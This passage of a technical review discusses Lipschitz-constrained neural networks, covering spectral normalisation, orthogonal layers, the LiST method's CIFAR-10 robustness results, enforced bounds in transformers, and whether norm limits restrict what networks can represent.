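Some researchers build the limit into the network instead of penalising large norms. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has a norm of 1 and the product of the norms is also 1. However, signals shrink in directions with smaller singular values. The two-by-two matrix from the first section has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, which become 1 and 1/3. A signal that lay in the weaker direction at each of ten such layers would shrink by a factor of 59,049.

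Orthogonal layers avoid this by setting every singular value to 1. They also remove the looseness that comes from misaligned layers, because an orthogonal layer scales all directions equally. Only the activation functions can then make the network's true Lipschitz constant smaller than the product of the layer norms.

Multiplying the scores of such a network by 4 gives a network with a Lipschitz limit L of 4. Chiron and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at several fixed limits. They also proposed LiST, which sets the limit during training. After each epoch, LiST finds the number T such that dividing the scores by T makes the network's confidence match its accuracy. It then divides L by T. An overconfident network has a T above 1, so its limit decreases. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L converged to within 3% of the same value, about 35. Adding an offset to the loss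 can require larger margins, which improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

The table gives percentage accuracies. As in the first section, AutoAttack has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the certificates cover 0.14.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
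| L = 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST | 86.59 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST with offset | 76.93 | 53.04 | 63.06 |
| Adversarial training, no limit | 86.99 | 61.88 | none |

The gap between clean and certified accuracy at a budget of 0.14 is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but that the certificates cannot show to be robust. It narrows from 88 percentage points at L = 128 to 38 at L = 16, 16 at L = 4 and 7 at L = 1. For LiST with the offset, it is 14 points. Training can therefore bring the certified bound close to the true robust accuracy, but the networks with the smallest gaps have clean accuracy 15 to 30 points below the 92.95% of the ordinary network in this study.

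How well the Lipschitz limit L predicts vulnerability here depends on the measure. Across the five fixed limits, the robustness gap in accuracy grows steadily with L, from 15.7 points to 55.8. But robust accuracy peaks at L = 4 and is lower at L = 1, because the tightest limit lowers clean accuracy so much. An engineer who chose the network with the smallest limit would therefore not get the highest robust accuracy.

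Adversarial training without a norm limit gives higher accuracy under attack than any of the constrained networks. It beats LiST with the offset by almost nine points under attack and by ten points on clean data, but a norm-based certificate can't guarantee any of its robustness.

The certificates also weaken on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, LiST reached 57.33% clean accuracy, 21.30% under AutoAttack and 10.39% certified. LiST's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 34.52% in one set of results and 25.78% in another set by Chiron and colleagues.

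### A 500-fold difference in the bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two small fully connected networks with the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%. One has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, about 500 times as high.

They trained the first network with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. After each update, they applied a "spectral soft cap", which replaces every singular value x with

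$$y+\alpha y^3,\qquad\text{where } y=x-\alpha x^3.$$

With α = 0.01, a singular value of 3 falls to 2.93, while one of 0.3 hardly changes. The size of Muon's update is known, so α can be just large enough to cancel any growth beyond the limit. The second network used AdamW, a more common optimiser, with ordinary weight decay.

Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root mean square. Converted to Euclidean length, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435, and the ratio is the same.

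The network with the lower bound was more robust. As the allowed ℓ2 perturbation grew, its accuracy stayed higher and the probability it gave to the correct class fell more slowly. Newhouse and colleagues plot the difference as curves and give no ratio, but it is very unlikely to be close to 500-fold. A perturbation of length 27.7 can turn any CIFAR-10 image plain grey, so even a perfect classifier would fail at that length. To be 500 times more fragile than that, the ordinary network would have to fail at about 0.055. The small CIFAR network that Weng and colleagues attacked needed an average perturbation of 0.264 before it predicted a randomly chosen target class. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, networks whose L differed 128-fold had accuracies of 47.45% and 32.76% under the same attack.

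Much of the 500-fold ratio could come from a difference in the scale of the networks' scores. The constrained network started with a lower average probability for the correct class, which suggests its scores were smaller. It would be fairer to compare each network's margin divided by its bound. The optimisers and learning rates also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norms.

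A tight bound has been harder to achieve in language models without losing accuracy. To get a finite bound for a transformer, Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention, replaced each residual connection with a weighted average and removed the normalisation layers. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

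That model's activations stayed far below their worst-case bound. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Capping every layer's norm at 16 evidently kept activations small, but multiplying such caps across a deep network still gives a bound too large to be useful.

### Does a small norm limit what a network can learn?

Huster and colleagues argue that penalising a product of norms limits the functions a network can represent. They trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the product of the two layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty lowered clean accuracy and increased the certified radius only up to a point. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly.

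In principle, much more robust classifiers exist. According to Huster and colleagues' measurements, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. One can therefore construct a function with a small Lipschitz constant that classifies those images correctly under any perturbation shorter than 2.29. Its score is highest at each known image and falls off steadily around it. Such a function memorises its examples and would probably do badly on new ones, but it shows that fitting the data doesn't require a network to be sensitive.

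They blame the way ReLU networks represent functions. As in the earlier calculation for |x|, a function that never gets steeper than 1 may require a product of norms of 2 or more, so penalizing the product makes it harder to fit the data. They call for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound.

One reply to this objection is to replace ReLU. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) uses an activation function that sorts neurons' values instead of setting negative ones to zero. For example, a first layer can turn x into the pair x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts the larger number first, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, and sorting never moves two inputs further apart,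 so the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, which is its exact value. The paper also proves that, for suitable choices of norm, such networks can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. This answers the objection about what these networks can represent, but it doesn't show that training will find a good one.

Another reply, specific to classification, is that dividing any classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with a constant of 1 and exactly the same predictions. Newhouse and colleagues cite Béthune and colleagues for this observation. A classifier limited to a constant of 1 can therefore have any decision boundary that one limited to 128 can have.

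In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy falls from 88.55% to 63.14% between those two limits, probably because of the loss function. With two classes and a margin of 0.5, a correctly classified image still has a loss of 0.47, and it affects the weight updates more than half as strongly as an image misclassified by the same amount. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by widening the margins of easy images instead of correcting the hard ones. If the scores are 128 times larger, the easy image has almost no loss and training concentrates on the mistakes. The drop in accuracy thus comes partly from the choice of loss function, which is why a temperature or an offset in the loss can move a network along the trade-off. This may not explain the whole drop, since even at L = 128 the network is 4.4 points less accurate than an ordinary one.

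### Norm limits and compression together

Chiron and colleagues and Newhouse and colleagues compare only uncompressed networks. Schotthöfer and colleagues and Feng and colleagues control the weights of compressed networks, as Lin and colleagues did for quantised ones, but they measure robustness only with attacks. Earlier studies such as HYDRA certified pruned networks using verifiers that track each neuron. Murray came closest to combining low precision with a norm-based certificate, but the method certified nothing at 16 bits.

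Pruning neurons can't raise a layer's norm, so a trained norm-limited network's Lipschitz bound would still hold after pruning, and only the margins would need recomputing. However, orthogonal layers are poorly suited to rank reduction because they scale every direction equally. Cutting a 100 by 100 orthogonal matrix to rank 10 discards 90 directions as strong as the 10 it keeps.

Training at low rank from the start looks more promising. The penalty by Schotthöfer and colleagues already pushes the singular values of S towards a common value. Fixing that value at 1 would give every layer a norm of 1 at any rank, and the product of norms would then provide a certificate without extra computation. The certificate would cover a useful radius only if the network could still produce a large enough margin at low rank.
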